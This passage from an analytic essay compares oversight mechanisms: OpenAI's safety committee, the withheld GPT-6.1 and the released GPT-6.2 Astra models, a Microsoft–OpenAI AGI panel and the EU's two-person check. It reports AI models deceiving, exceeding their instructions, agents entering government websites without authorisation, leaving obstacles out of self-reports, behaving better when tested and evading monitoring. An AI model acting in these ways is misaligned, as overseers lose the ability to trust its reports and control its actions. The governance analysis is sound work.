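He may well notice faults that a retired general or a company lawyer would miss, but he would probably need two colleagues on the five-member committee to agree before it could act on them.

Christiano also writes that by joining he neither endorses nor criticizes OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee can't meet that standard while its proceedings stay secret. The American surveillance court is also secretive, but it publishes yearly counts of what it refuses.

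### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

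The published accounts don't support reading this as the committee's first public veto, although it came less than three weeks after Christiano's announcement. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to OpenAI and the concerns behind it to the company's researchers. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI made it without any outside authority. None of the three reports mentions the committee.

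Most likely, the company's management made the decision after its own staff reported bad test results. That is how the 2025 framework describes the process. The committee may still have had some influence. Management might have consulted it privately, or dropped the model because it expected the members to object, much as Congress drops provisions it expects a president to veto. But the case can't be counted as a refusal by the committee unless somebody involved says so.

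It does show that a company will sometimes refuse to release its own product even when that could lose it customers. The announcement came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to models from rival Anthropic. Refusing may also have helped the company. It had already paused training of its most advanced models the previous week, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. Altman was calling for the industry to slow down, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Releasing a model that had just done badly on tests for this kind of agent behaviour would have been awkward.

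Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. A company with strong financial reasons to have the best model on the market can't be relied on to keep refusing, and its competitors might not refuse at all. He wants governments to assess models and decide which are safe enough to release.

### How GPT-6.2 Astra was cleared

A refusal may not last long. OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model while it worked on the faults, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, fifty days after holding back GPT-6.1. The company claimed that the new model beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI therefore had a good deal to gain from releasing it.

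The public explanation again comes from the company as a whole. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's assessment that the model reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and, for the first time in a public release, the High level for AI self-improvement. In the framework, High means the model helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as a skilled engineering assistant for each of them would. The assessment begins with "we determined" and doesn't name who made the decision. OpenAI also says it applied its strongest safeguards yet, which helps explain the release but doesn't show who approved it.

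GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, which measure whether a model does what its developers intend. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and was better at evading some kinds of monitoring. The omissions are especially important because OpenAI had given deception as a reason for holding back GPT-6.1. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it can pass on a second attempt with the fault still present, so a committee would need evidence beyond a better score that the developers had removed the cause.

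The day before this release, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules for settling disputes and publishing results. It may eventually help the committee, which would depend less on management if the assessors reported to it directly.

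### Two other designs

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems generally smarter than humans. Previously OpenAI's own board would have decided. Verification would have saved OpenAI a great deal of money at Microsoft's expense, because OpenAI would have stopped paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. It could also have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods early.

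The companies' announcement did not explain who would choose the experts, who would brief them or how they would vote. In April 2026 the companies changed the agreement so that the payments would continue until 2030, up to a cap, whatever OpenAI's technology achieved. This removed the panel's main purpose, and neither company is known to have appointed anyone to it. So when Brockman said of AGI in September, "I think we're there," his remark did not trigger a review. The two companies had created this check by contract, so they could remove it by changing the contract. OpenAI would find it harder to abolish its safety committee, because it made promises about the committee to two state governments.

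The European Union's AI Act contains a much narrower check. Under Article 14, an organisation that uses an AI system to identify someone at a distance by their face or other physical features may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Either person can block the action by declining to confirm the match, so this is a single-refusal rule with two members. The Act exempts policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match could do the most harm in those areas.

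The rule has no track record yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to December 2027. The two checkers may also make the same mistakes, since both compare the same images and know that the machine has already found a match.

| | OpenAI's safety committee | Microsoft and OpenAI's AGI panel | EU two-person check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who briefs it** | The company's leadership, with some contact with safety staff | Not announced | The identification system supplies the match |
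| **Voting rule** | Not published; probably a majority | Not announced | Both people must confirm |
| **Cost of refusal** | A delayed product and lost sales | OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft | A lost lead, or a delay |
| **What outsiders can see** | Neither votes nor refusals | No known proceedings | System logs must identify the checkers, but are not public |
| **State in December 2026** | Active | Main purpose removed | Postponed to December 2027 |

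Of the three, only the EU rule specifies a vote, and it covers the smallest question. It asks two people to check whether a face matches a photograph, which they can do in minutes. None of the three designs combines a clear voting rule, independent information and a public record for a decision as large as releasing a frontier model, let alone carrying out a plan for the world.

### Judging a model and judging a plan

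A model is easier to test than a plan for the world because people can run a model many times before deciding whether to release it, but can't run the plan even once without carrying it out. If some kind of misbehaviour never appeared in 54,000 trials, the testers could be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 1 in 18,000 similar tasks. That assumes the trials resemble real use and the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

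Reviewers of a model can also compare it with, for example, the previous version, and they have a fairly definite idea of what they are trying to prevent. The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A panel judging a plan would also have to weigh changes that kill nobody but alter who governs, who owns what and how people live.

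A company can release a model in stages and correct some mistakes afterwards. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to selected business users first and monitored the model's tool use after release. The governance framework requires the company to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. A panel could usefully ask for the same record for an AI's plan, but the list of conditions would be of little use if the plan became irreversible before anyone noticed that one had been met.

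A plan is easier to judge than a model release in one respect, because it states what the AI intends to do. A panel member can point to a specific clause, such as one that gives a company permanent control of the world's grain. A committee deciding on a release has to judge how the model will tend to behave when millions of people use it for purposes that nobody has listed.

Another difference is that the committee deals with executives, whose commercial interests are easy to understand and who are no cleverer than its members. The model can still influence the evidence by behaving well in tests, but it doesn't write the case for its own release or choose when to make it. A panel judging an AI's plan would face a proposer that wrote its own case and chose when to present it.

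Finally, refusing a release doesn't stop the company from running the model internally. The agents that entered government websites did so without anyone's permission, and OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use it. A final-approval panel has the same weakness, because somebody has already built and run the AI by the time the panel reads its plan.
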